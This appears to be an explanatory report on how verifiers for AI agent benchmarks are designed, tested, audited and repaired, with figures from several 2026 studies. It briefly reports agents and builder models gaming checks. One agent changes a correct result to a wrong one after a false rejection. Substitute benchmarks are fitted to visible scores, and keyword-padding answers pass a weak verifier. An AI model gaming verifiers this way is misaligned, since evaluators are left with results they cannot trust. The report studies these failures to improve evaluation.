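Programmers test software on examples for which they already know the right answer, and designers can test verifiers in the same way. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe five tests of this kind, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, describe six that partly overlap with them. For the invented refund task, the work would go roughly like this:

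1. List everything a correct run must do and where the evidence will be. The customer's request mentions only the refund. The shop's policy adds the identity check and her confirmation, and she should also hear that the money is on its way. The refund appears in the database, but the other three requirements appear only in the log.
2. Write a reference solution, run it in the real environment, and make sure it passes.
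3. Collect other valid solutions, which must pass too.
4. Add near misses, which are runs with one small fault each, and an empty run in which the agent does nothing. All of these must fail.
5. Investigate every unexpected verdict by going back to the requirements, since the mistake may be in the example rather than the verifier.
6. Delete one check from the verifier and run all the examples again. At least one verdict should change. Put the check back and repeat with the next one.
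7. Run everything three times. If a verdict changes, something in the environment or the verifier is unstable.

Suppose the verifier has one check for each of the four requirements. A small set of examples could look like this:

| Example run | Right verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the customer by email, gets a "yes", refunds $54, tells her | pass | A correct run can pass |
| Finds her by name and zip code instead | pass | The identity check accepts both permitted methods |
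| Looks at the order twice | pass | Harmless extra calls don't matter |
| Skips the identity check | fail | Identity check |
| Refunds the money, then asks for confirmation | fail | Confirmation check |
| Refunds $53 | fail | Refund check |
| Never tells her about the refund | fail | Notification check |
| Does nothing | fail | The verifier doesn't pass everything |

With this set, deleting any one of the four checks lets one near miss through. If the designer had forgotten the run that asks for confirmation too late, deleting the confirmation check would change no results, which would reveal that a run was missing. The empty run would still fail without the confirmation check because it fails the other checks too, so each near miss should have only one fault.

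Deleting checks shows that each one affects the verdict, but not that it is strict enough. An identity check that accepts any lookup, even an unsuccessful one, would still give the right verdict on all eight examples. Catching that mistake requires a ninth example, in which the lookup returns nothing and the agent continues anyway. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own tests, which show only that a verifier can classify the examples they built.

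In one of their tests, Yin and colleagues look for two examples that give the verifier identical information but need opposite verdicts. Finding such a pair can save a designer from trying to write a verifier that cannot work. If the verifier has access only to the database, the reference solution and the run that skips the identity check are such a pair. The designer then has to give the verifier the log or drop the identity-check requirement.

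All this takes many examples. Yin and colleagues built 4,993 for 222 tasks, or about 22 per task. A program can often produce near misses by removing a step from the reference solution or changing a value. Valid alternatives are harder to produce. Of the 1,344 in the set, 840 differ from the reference only cosmetically, which leaves about two per task that use a different method. Someone has to think of those methods, and the ones nobody thinks of cause false fails later.

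Even running the reference solution can be a lot of work. When Zhang and colleagues tried 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the reference solution failed on 22 and produced no verdict on 10, and the environment for one more task wouldn't build. They blamed their own set-up, not the verifiers, but they lost half the tasks before their audit could start.

### Documented labour

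Few papers report how many hours their verifiers took, and none of the projects described here gives a cost in money. The available figures also combine verifiers with other work. For *WildClawBench*, Ding and colleagues report the whole team's time. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the number of people who screened an existing set of coding tasks, but not their hours. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives the fullest account, covering both the checking before OSWorld's release and the repairs afterwards.

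| Work | Labour | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| *WildClawBench*: writing tasks and reference answers, filtering, refining | 8 researchers for 2 weeks | 1.3 working days for each of 60 final tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified: screening 1,699 existing tasks | 93 developers, 3 reviews per task | 10 reviews for each of the 500 tasks kept |
| OSWorld: four rounds of checks before release | over 400 hours | just over an hour for each of 369 tasks |
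| OSWorld: repairing about 300 reported issues | about 10 people for 2 months | 10 hours per issue, if everyone worked full time |

The benchmark had more than 400 hours of checks before its release and hundreds of hours of maintenance since, but other organisations still reported about 300 issues. If the repair team worked full time, it spent around 3,200 hours on them, eight times as long as the original checks took. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes more people than it had imagined, and it advises future designers to budget much more for maintenance.

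The wages in *GDPval* come to about $54 an hour. At that rate, building *WildClawBench* would have cost roughly $34,000, while one run of Claude Opus 4.7 on all 60 tasks cost about $77. The OSWorld repairs would have cost roughly $170,000 at the same rate, but the actual cost was presumably lower because students did much of the work.

Screening also reduces the number of usable tasks. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks that its developers reviewed. The developers flagged 61.1% of the reviewed tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions and 38.3% because the description was too vague, and many tasks had both problems. A serious complaint from one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task. OpenAI accepted losing some good tasks in exchange for more confidence in the rest.

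A benchmark can also go out with its verifiers unfinished. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) introduce EvolveTool-Bench, which tests agents that write their own tools and reuse them in later tasks. It has 99 tasks, but the main results leave out all 11 that involve web services, because their verifiers weren't complete. Another 24 are ungraded warm-ups. Of the remaining 64, 51 have verifiers:

| Type of task | With a verifier |
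|---|---|
| Needs a new tool | 15 of 16 |
| Can reuse an earlier tool | 15 of 16 |
| Repeats an earlier job after the set of tools has changed | 8 of 8 |
| Combines several tools | 4 of 8 |
| Contains unusual or faulty input | 9 of 16 |

The gaps are mostly in the more complicated tasks, where a correct result is presumably harder to define. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy deserve credit for publishing this table and not counting unchecked tasks as successes. But the main results provide less evidence about combining tools and handling bad input than the benchmark was designed to provide. A designer short of time could easily end up with a benchmark of only the tasks that were easy to check.

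### How often published verifiers are wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked whether agents had really failed in 150 trials that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models first reviewed every trial, including its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the trials, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

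| Benchmark | Failures audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. One WebArena agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. One OSWorld task was broken because it required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data. On AssistantBench, the wrong verdicts all came from agents running into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to block bots), not from errors in the verifier.

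If 10.7% of failures are false fails, an agent that scores 40% should have scored about 46%. This estimate is rough because the rate varies between benchmarks and the samples are small. The study found no errors in 24 WorkArena trials, but the true error rate there could still be up to about 14%. The study also sampled no passes, so it can't show whether false passes would cancel out the correction.

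Yin and colleagues audited verifiers because they wanted to use them as a standard, and removed 45 of 267 tasks for defects. Of those 45 tasks, 35 shared one bug, which made the program that read Terminal-Bench's test results count skipped tests as passed. The audit ended with the removal of all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, five tasks whose answer keys contradicted the rules about default values, and three with faults in how the verifier read test results. A bug in a shared program can affect dozens of tasks, but one repair fixes them all, while mistakes in checks written for single tasks have to be found and fixed one by one.

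Zhang and colleagues looked mainly for false passes. For 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a program turned each reference solution into near misses, an empty run, and two harmless variations. The verifiers for 89 tasks judged every run correctly. Another 33 rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and on average they caught only 53% of the near misses for their task. The other 24 were airline tasks in which the correct run changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. For 23 of these, the verifier checks nothing else, so the agent gets full marks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist had described this weakness in the original *τ-bench* a year earlier.

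None of the 146 verifiers rejected a valid variation, but the variations were trivial, such as an extra lookup. The verifiers might still wrongly fail more inventive solutions, like the cabin upgrade that Claude Opus 4.5 found.

The same team found errors in five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one part removed |
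| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 pass a wrong solution or fail a right one |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use, graded by an LLM judge) | 500 | 72 get two different verdicts on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a faulty result |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a faulty result |

These percentages don't rank the benchmarks, because Zhang and colleagues wrote much sharper near misses for some than for others. For the last two, they damaged the correct output in standard ways, such as multiplying a number by 1.1, without looking at what the verifier checks. They consider DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers the strongest they examined, even though a third of those verifiers accepted an incomplete solution.

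The errors in Agents' Last Exam show why long verifiers are hard to get right. Its 82 checking programs contain about 43,000 lines of code. One of them compares five totals from a set of transactions but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it would accept a result that assigned them all to an unknown customer. A language model read the code and reported 723 suspected faults, and a second model, told to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. The team could test 70 of those by running an example, and confirmed 36. Two proved false, and 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks.

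Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 concerned verifiers that were too lenient and 29 concerned ones that were too strict. These counts don't show that verifiers in general are too lenient, because an audit finds false passes when it starts from near misses and false fails when it starts from failed trials, so a designer needs to look for both.

### Errors larger than the gaps between agents

These errors can change rankings because they affect some agents more than others. Dong, Zhan and Hu tested this on the top 30 entries for SWE-bench Verified as of September 2026. Stricter tests that other researchers had written for the same bugs rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, which is more variation than chance would explain. The typical spread was about two percentage points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were usually 0.2 to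 0.4 points apart.

The official scores don't separate the top 23 of the 30 agents. Better verifiers, with stricter tests, reduce that leading group to five.

The stricter tests didn't produce a reliable order within a group. They reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbours that had different scores, but about eight pairs also reversed when Dong, Zhan and Hu deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random. The original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The ten best agents span only 3.6 points, and with 500 tasks the benchmark reliably detects differences of about 6.3 points. Separating these agents would take more tasks, more trials or more information from each task, as well as better verifiers.

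The analysis assumes that the stricter tests are right, and it could only simulate the effect of false fails because nobody has published false-fail figures for each agent. It is still useful for deciding whether to spend money on repairing verifiers. Repairs help a team that wants to know how good agents are, or which few are in front, but repairs alone probably won't settle which agent is first and which is second on a crowded leaderboard.

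### Why finished verifiers need repairs

A verifier can stop working after release even if nobody changes it. Many of OSWorld's tasks used live websites, and XLANG Lab lists how those sites changed. Speedtest.net removed the export button that one task depended on, a car rental site started showing CAPTCHAs, and several others rearranged their pages, which broke the programs that read them. Tasks about future bookings expired. The team replaced some of the sites, extended booking periods from four months to at least eight, and marked tasks that are likely to break again.

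Better agents also reveal mistakes in tasks that weaker ones never reached. One OSWorld task was to set a custom background in a code editor. The designers had marked it as impossible because the editor has no such setting, but agents did it with an extension. Another task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The designers hadn't considered that the blank line between them might or might not be double-spaced, depending on how the agent selected the text. In cases like these, XLANG Lab often added the new solution to the answer key and left the instructions unchanged.

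Many users who find a mistake in OSWorld never report it. XLANG Lab found that they had little to gain from reporting it, and that some changed their own copies of the tasks instead. Two laboratories could then publish OSWorld scores based on different versions of the tasks. To prevent this, XLANG Lab now offers to run agents itself and lists those results as verified.

A designer can avoid much of this by replacing live websites with frozen copies, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends. But frozen public tasks can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test.

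### SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench, released in 2023, checks an agent's bug fix with the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. Those tests weren't written to grade other fixes, so they sometimes require details that the bug report never mentions. One test passed only if the fix produced a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. In 2024, OpenAI removed the tasks that reviewers had flagged as unfair, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the screened set, SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase.

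Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. For its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported.

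| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks chosen for being hard to pass, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. That is enough to explain the slowdown, because if those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

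In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so an agent that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another task, the tests check three bugs that the programmers had fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

OpenAI also found that the tasks had leaked. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and the software release that had introduced it.

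The leak and the faulty tests make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model can pass only if it remembers the original fix. The faulty tasks can therefore raise the scores of models that have seen the answers, and may determine which model leads the leaderboard. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

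OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, after an audit found almost 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing, instead of taking them from existing projects. It also says that newer models can find faults in tests that would recently have been too expensive to look for, so audits may be getting cheaper.

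Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still reports results for the benchmark, but labels it "Flawed" and includes only the 484 tasks that work on Epoch's systems. Epoch also made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

### Repairs and old scores

Every repair changes what a score means. Anthropic's corrections to the airline tasks of τ²-bench raised some models' scores much more than others', so adding a fixed amount to the old scores would not convert them to new ones. XLANG Lab tried to limit such changes by fixing OSWorld's verifiers and leaving the tasks alone wherever possible. That keeps the agent's job the same, but a trial that used to fail may now pass.

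Eight OSWorld tasks use Google Drive and often fail to start. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab lets testers set these tasks up by hand or leave them out, and treats both kinds of score as comparable. An agent that passes 217 of the other 361 tasks and none of these eight would score 60.1% without them and 58.8% with them. That gap is larger than most gaps between neighbours on a crowded leaderboard.

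*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more open about what its new version changes. The benchmark tests command-line projects that take hours. Wider use of the first version had exposed faults in both the tasks and the scoring software. Three of the faults stopped some tasks from producing a score. The team repaired them, separated the grading more strictly from the agent, and reran the affected trials. It kept all 46 original tasks, added 31, and raised the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours.

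An agent's score could therefore rise because of a repair, an easier mix of tasks, or the extra time. Time has a large effect: 42% of successes came after the first hour, and with a one-hour limit, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. The new version also records a score every 30 minutes, so readers can use the 90-minute scores on the 46 original tasks to remove most of the effect of the new tasks and the longer limit. Any remaining change in score comes mainly from the repairs.

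Rerunning old agents on the repaired benchmark is the most direct way to compare scores across two versions, but it is expensive and works only while providers still offer the old models. Without reruns, most new scores soon can't be compared with earlier ones. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined 57 reports that seven developers published with their main models between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of the results on agent benchmarks used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness as the developer's previous report.

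They propose a scoring rule that should make new versions necessary less often. It applies to tasks that measure a quantity, such as how fast a program runs. Let J be the agent's result, B a fixed starting point and R the result of a reference solution. A run that passes the basic checks then scores

log(J ÷ B) ÷ log(R ÷ B), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3.

Suppose the reference solution makes a program twice as fast. An agent that matches that speedup scores 1, and an agent that makes the program four times as fast scores 2. Under an ordinary pass mark, both would get the same score. On a set of 40 programming contests, the ten best models tied when the pass mark was the median human result, but this rule separated them into three groups. The test therefore stays useful after agents overtake the reference. Because B and R stay fixed, they can also link an old version of the test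 to a new one. In one trial, rerunning just three agents linked two halves of the contest set almost as accurately as rerunning every old model.

The rule suits only some benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tasks measure a quantity and compare it with a threshold. Samples of 20 to 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and τ²-bench contained no such tasks. In the refund task, a customer who is owed $54 must receive exactly $54, so no result can score higher than a correct one. The task's designer still has to write, test and repair a separate check for each requirement.

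## Can models write the verifiers?

If a language model could write a reliable verifier from the task alone, new benchmark tasks would become much cheaper, since a verifier can take more work than the task it checks. Models can already write a verifier for a few cents. But in tests published in October and November 2026, model-written verifiers often rejected correct work, and the models often didn't catch this in their own testing.

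### A program or a judge?

The main alternative to writing a verifier program is an LLM judge, which needs calibration and costs money on every trial. A program costs more up front but almost nothing to run.

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written checking programs with direct judgments by a model, which queried the service's records to judge each result from scratch. The tasks took place in copies of office services such as Slack and Box, and two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, were tested in both roles. The figures are medians.

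| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one program | $0.017 | $0.077 |
| Judging one set of 9 or 12 results | $0.019 | $0.098 |
| Checks needed before the program is cheaper | 12 | 10 |

A benchmark that runs 20 agents three times each needs 60 checks per task, so the program is much cheaper than the judge. It is also faster, taking 0.6 seconds per check with Flash, compared with 21 seconds for the judge.

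Both prices are small compared with the cost of labour. At the $54 an hour implied by *GDPval*, a minute of a person's time costs 90 cents, about twelve times the price of a program written by Pro. The saving therefore depends mostly on how much human checking each program needs.

The two methods also make different mistakes. On 36 tasks that tested whether the agent had handled a whole set of items, Flash's programs accepted 3.5% of the incorrect results, while its judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of the correct results, while the judge accepted 98.6%. On results from ordinary agent runs, the judge was more accurate overall. A judge is probably the better choice for a task that will be used only a few times or has many good answers.

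A judge can also run its own tests. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) gives six roles to language models, which list a task's requirements, check them in a copy of the final environment and save the evidence. On 36 command-line tasks, each with both correct and incorrect runs, this system ranked a correct run first on 30 tasks. The same model did so on 24 when it scored the runs from their transcripts. The gap may overstate the benefit, because a correct run that ties for first counts as a success, and the system's few verdict levels make ties more likely.

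Sun and colleagues' system also caught a false pass by an official verifier. The task was to write a fast function for a matrix calculation, and the official tests checked its answer on only one random matrix of each size. The system tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the function was wrong. However, runs took about ten times as long when the system was attached to a working agent, so it is more suitable for auditing a verifier than for grading every trial.

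### VerifierBench

*VerifierBench* (Yin and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well models write verifiers, using 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. For each task, a model receives what an agent solving it would receive, plus the format of the verifier's input and output. The model has 90 minutes to write the verifier program. It can test drafts on solutions it makes up, but it is not given the official solution.

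The finished program then judges a hidden set of solutions. Across all tasks, 1,566 of these are correct and 3,427 are wrong, including 798 attacks, such as faked signs of success. The score is

score = % of correct solutions accepted + % of wrong solutions rejected − 100,

with both percentages averaged over tasks. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

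Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in one harness, called Pi. These are the top four and the last:

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions (79% to 96%) than at accepting correct ones (21% to 70%). Claude Opus 4.8 did better in its maker's harness, Claude Code, where it scored 66.2, the best result overall. But all four GPT models tested in OpenAI's Codex harness scored lower with it, by 4 to 27 points.

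The type of task makes a large difference:

| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Correct accepted (average) | Wrong rejected (average) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79% | 86% | 85.2 |
| Interactions and final state | 80 | 28% | 85% | 34.6 |
| Code changes | 47 | 40% | 91% | 76.9 |

Results are weakest on the second type, which includes the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. No model accepted even half of the correct solutions there. A designer could reasonably try a generated verifier for tool calls, but one for a refund or a booking is likely to be wrong.

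Most of the false fails come from programs that reject everything, which account for 88% to 96% of all rejected correct solutions for the nine models with detailed records. These programs also inflate the share of wrong solutions rejected, since a program that always returns "fail" rejects every wrong solution. In a separate batch written by GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs rejected everything. Without them, the average share of wrong solutions rejected falls from 93–95% to roughly 90%.

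### The credit-card case

GPT-6 Astra wrote one of these programs in Claude Code. The agent's task was to submit a customer's credit card application and record why an account was being closed. The program had to make sure that the agent changed nothing else, so GPT-6 Astra made it reject any run that used a tool outside an allowed list.

The list left out a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the tool only reads data and the task allows it. All nine correct solutions in the hidden set used this tool, so the program rejected them for containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", without checking the application.

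GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the program on a correct solution of its own, but the test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running the environment. The test couldn't have exposed the mistake anyway, because that solution didn't use the dispute lookup. The model reported in its final message that the testing was incomplete, but submitted the program anyway.

Other programs failed in similar ways. One had to recognise an order containing three office items (a keyboard, headphones and a chair). Its list of office words didn't include "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected every correct solution. Another checked a bug fix and banned changes to any file named `__init__.py`, although the correct fix was in one. Its author's tests all passed because they changed a different file.

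Yin and colleagues traced the fault in each of 16 programs to a requirement that the task didn't contain. Eight had passed their authors' tests, but only because the test solutions happened to meet the extra requirement. The other eight had never accepted a correct solution. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its score by about one point or less. In the Pi harness, it ran out of test runs on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, up from 4 at low effort. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, it ran out of test runs before writing the first version of the program.

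### Better instructions

Veritas (November 2026), the system by Zhang and colleagues, gives a coding agent three kinds of help:

- A statement of the evidence the verifier will have, such as the conversation and the database before and after. If the database can settle a question, it overrides anything said in the conversation. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the verifier skips it.
- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, for requirements that the task doesn't state.
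- Nine writing principles. One tells the agent to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and another to make sure that the finished file loads.

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), after removing tasks and solutions where they had found the official verifier to be wrong. They counted a missing verdict as a wrong one.

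| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the seven | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, but not by much. Its lead over Claude Code on τ²-bench is 0.06, which is less than the 0.08 difference between two identical runs of Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues also used the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks while designing Veritas. The other two benchmarks are a fairer test because they were added after the design was fixed. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's own harness beat Veritas on all three benchmarks with results.

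The spread among the ordinary harnesses is larger than Veritas's lead, and some of it comes from verifiers that returned no verdict. On Terminal-Bench, the harness pi returned no verdict on 67 of 189 solutions and had a kappa of 0.05. On the remaining solutions, its kappa was 0.67, the highest of any harness.

The rule library helps on τ²-bench, where removing it lowers the kappa from 0.79 to 0.47. In one task, a customer with silver membership books a basic economy flight and asks for her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one bag, but the model writing the verifier doesn't see the policy. Claude Code without the library noticed that no basic economy booking in the database had any bags, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a verifier that rejected the correct booking. With the library, it found a related rule and worked out that she was allowed one bag.

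That rule, like all the library's airline rules, came from another τ²-bench task, so a designer working in a new field would have to collect rules first. Where a written policy exists, giving it to the model would be simpler.

Extra information can also make a verifier worse. When Veritas had the extra information but not the nine writing principles, its kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the same harness with no help. The model used the information to add more checks, which rejected more correct solutions.

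Even with the principles, Veritas is too strict on Terminal-Bench. Its verifiers rejected 97% of the runs in which the agent did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the official solutions.

Some verifiers are instead too lenient, which the kappa can hide. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the positions of an unnamed feature in six protein sequences. Two other harnesses, each running a different model, wrote verifiers based on a guessed answer, and these rejected the correct one. With the same two models, the verifiers from Veritas checked the format and whether each position held the right amino acid. They agreed with every official verdict, but the wrong solutions in the test had missing or damaged answer files. An agent that listed the wrong positions of the right amino acid could still pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge than the ones they constructed.

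### When the starting data change

A verifier is more useful if it still works after the task's starting data change. A designer could then make new versions of a public task whose answers may have leaked, without writing a new verifier each time.

*AgentProofBench* tests this on 48 tasks. In one, the agent has to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. The status is "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in the changed data. A good verifier compares the status before and after the run. One of Pro's programs hard-coded "Active" instead, so on the changed data it rejected the correct result and accepted a wrong one.

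Such mistakes were uncommon. Each model wrote 96 programs, and the prompt told it to read the requirements from the starting data.

| Programs with no errors | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| On the original data | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
| On the changed data | 83 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| On the changed data, including an old answer that is now wrong | 82 of 96 | 79 of 96 |
| Same tests, with programs written for the changed data | 82 of 96 | 86 of 96 |

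With Flash, reusing a program worked about as well as writing a new one. New programs did somewhat better with Pro, although the difference in average accuracy could be due to chance.

These programs accepted about 89% of the correct results on the changed data, compared with an average of 28% for similar tasks in *VerifierBench*. The tasks are probably easier to check, because the instructions spell out the required changes and the program can look them up in the service's records. Stronger models don't explain the difference, since programs by DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted only 34% in *VerifierBench*. Clear instructions may therefore matter as much as a better model.

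A false fail does more damage if the agent is told about it while still working. In one run, an agent correctly assigned some issues to a company's current Backend team, but the verifier rejected the result. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the verifier accepted this wrong version. Ning and colleagues found that asking agents to keep checking their work led to more correct results than using these verifiers to decide when to stop.

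### Can agents build a cheaper benchmark?

A more ambitious idea is to have an agent write both the tasks and the verifier. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to build cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each builder had up to 16 hours to write roughly 50 short tasks that would rank ten models in the same order as the original benchmark. It could see the original scores and runs of seven of these models, while the other three stayed hidden until the end.

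The main measure is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order. Random guessing would get about half of them right.

| Builder | Same order as Terminal-Bench | Same order as SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44% | 43% |

Half of the ten substitutes did worse than guessing. The original ranking isn't fully reliable either, since Dong, Zhan and Hu found that SWE-bench Verified can't distinguish most of its leading agents from one another. Even a good substitute would therefore disagree with it on some pairs. But that can't explain scores this close to chance, so these substitutes aren't a sound basis for choosing a model.

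Some builders fitted their benchmarks to the answers they had already collected. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 90% agreement on the seven visible models while building its substitute for SWE-bench. When Zhu and colleagues collected new answers from the same models, agreement fell to 55%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's substitute got 70% of the pairs of visible models right, but only 14% of the pairs that included a hidden model.

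The verifiers could also be very poor. One written by GPT-5.4 checked for keywords, signs of code and tests, and a certain answer length, so it gave high scores to answers that contained only the right keywords, some padding and a function that did nothing. Its ranking of the visible models had looked good, so agreement with known scores can't replace testing a verifier on wrong solutions.

### What to delegate

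Models can write the first draft of a verifier, and they can repair it once someone has found a correct solution that it rejects. Ning and colleagues examined 149 correct results that 22 programs had rejected. The programs had mishandled a format or an identifier in 109 of these cases. Ning and colleagues edited the rules with a model's help, and the programs then accepted all 149 results. The programs still rejected all 18 wrong results available for comparison, although four programs had no wrong results to test.

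A person can help most by supplying one solution known to be correct. In GPT-6 Astra's separate batch, 69 to 76 of the 222 verifier programs accepted no correct solution, so running each program on a single correct solution would have exposed all of them. Of the programs that accepted at least one correct solution, 84% to 89% accepted them all. Good designers already write such a solution to show that the task is possible, so this check adds little work.

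Catching the remaining faulty programs requires correct solutions that differ from one another. The small example set for the refund task already includes three. One of them takes a harmless extra look at the order, and it would catch the kind of mistake made in the credit-card case. A model can suggest more variations, but a person should check them against the shop's policy. If the same model writes the solutions and the verifier, both may contain the same misreading.

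Wrong solutions are easier to delegate, because a program can make many of them. They are still necessary, since even the verifiers that accepted some correct work also accepted about one in ten wrong solutions. Yin and colleagues also recommend tracing every check back to the instructions or rules, and saving some test runs for the final version. They haven't measured how much either step helps.

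For a task like the protein puzzle, someone also has to supply the correct answer. A verifier written without it can only check the format of a response or compare the response with a guess.
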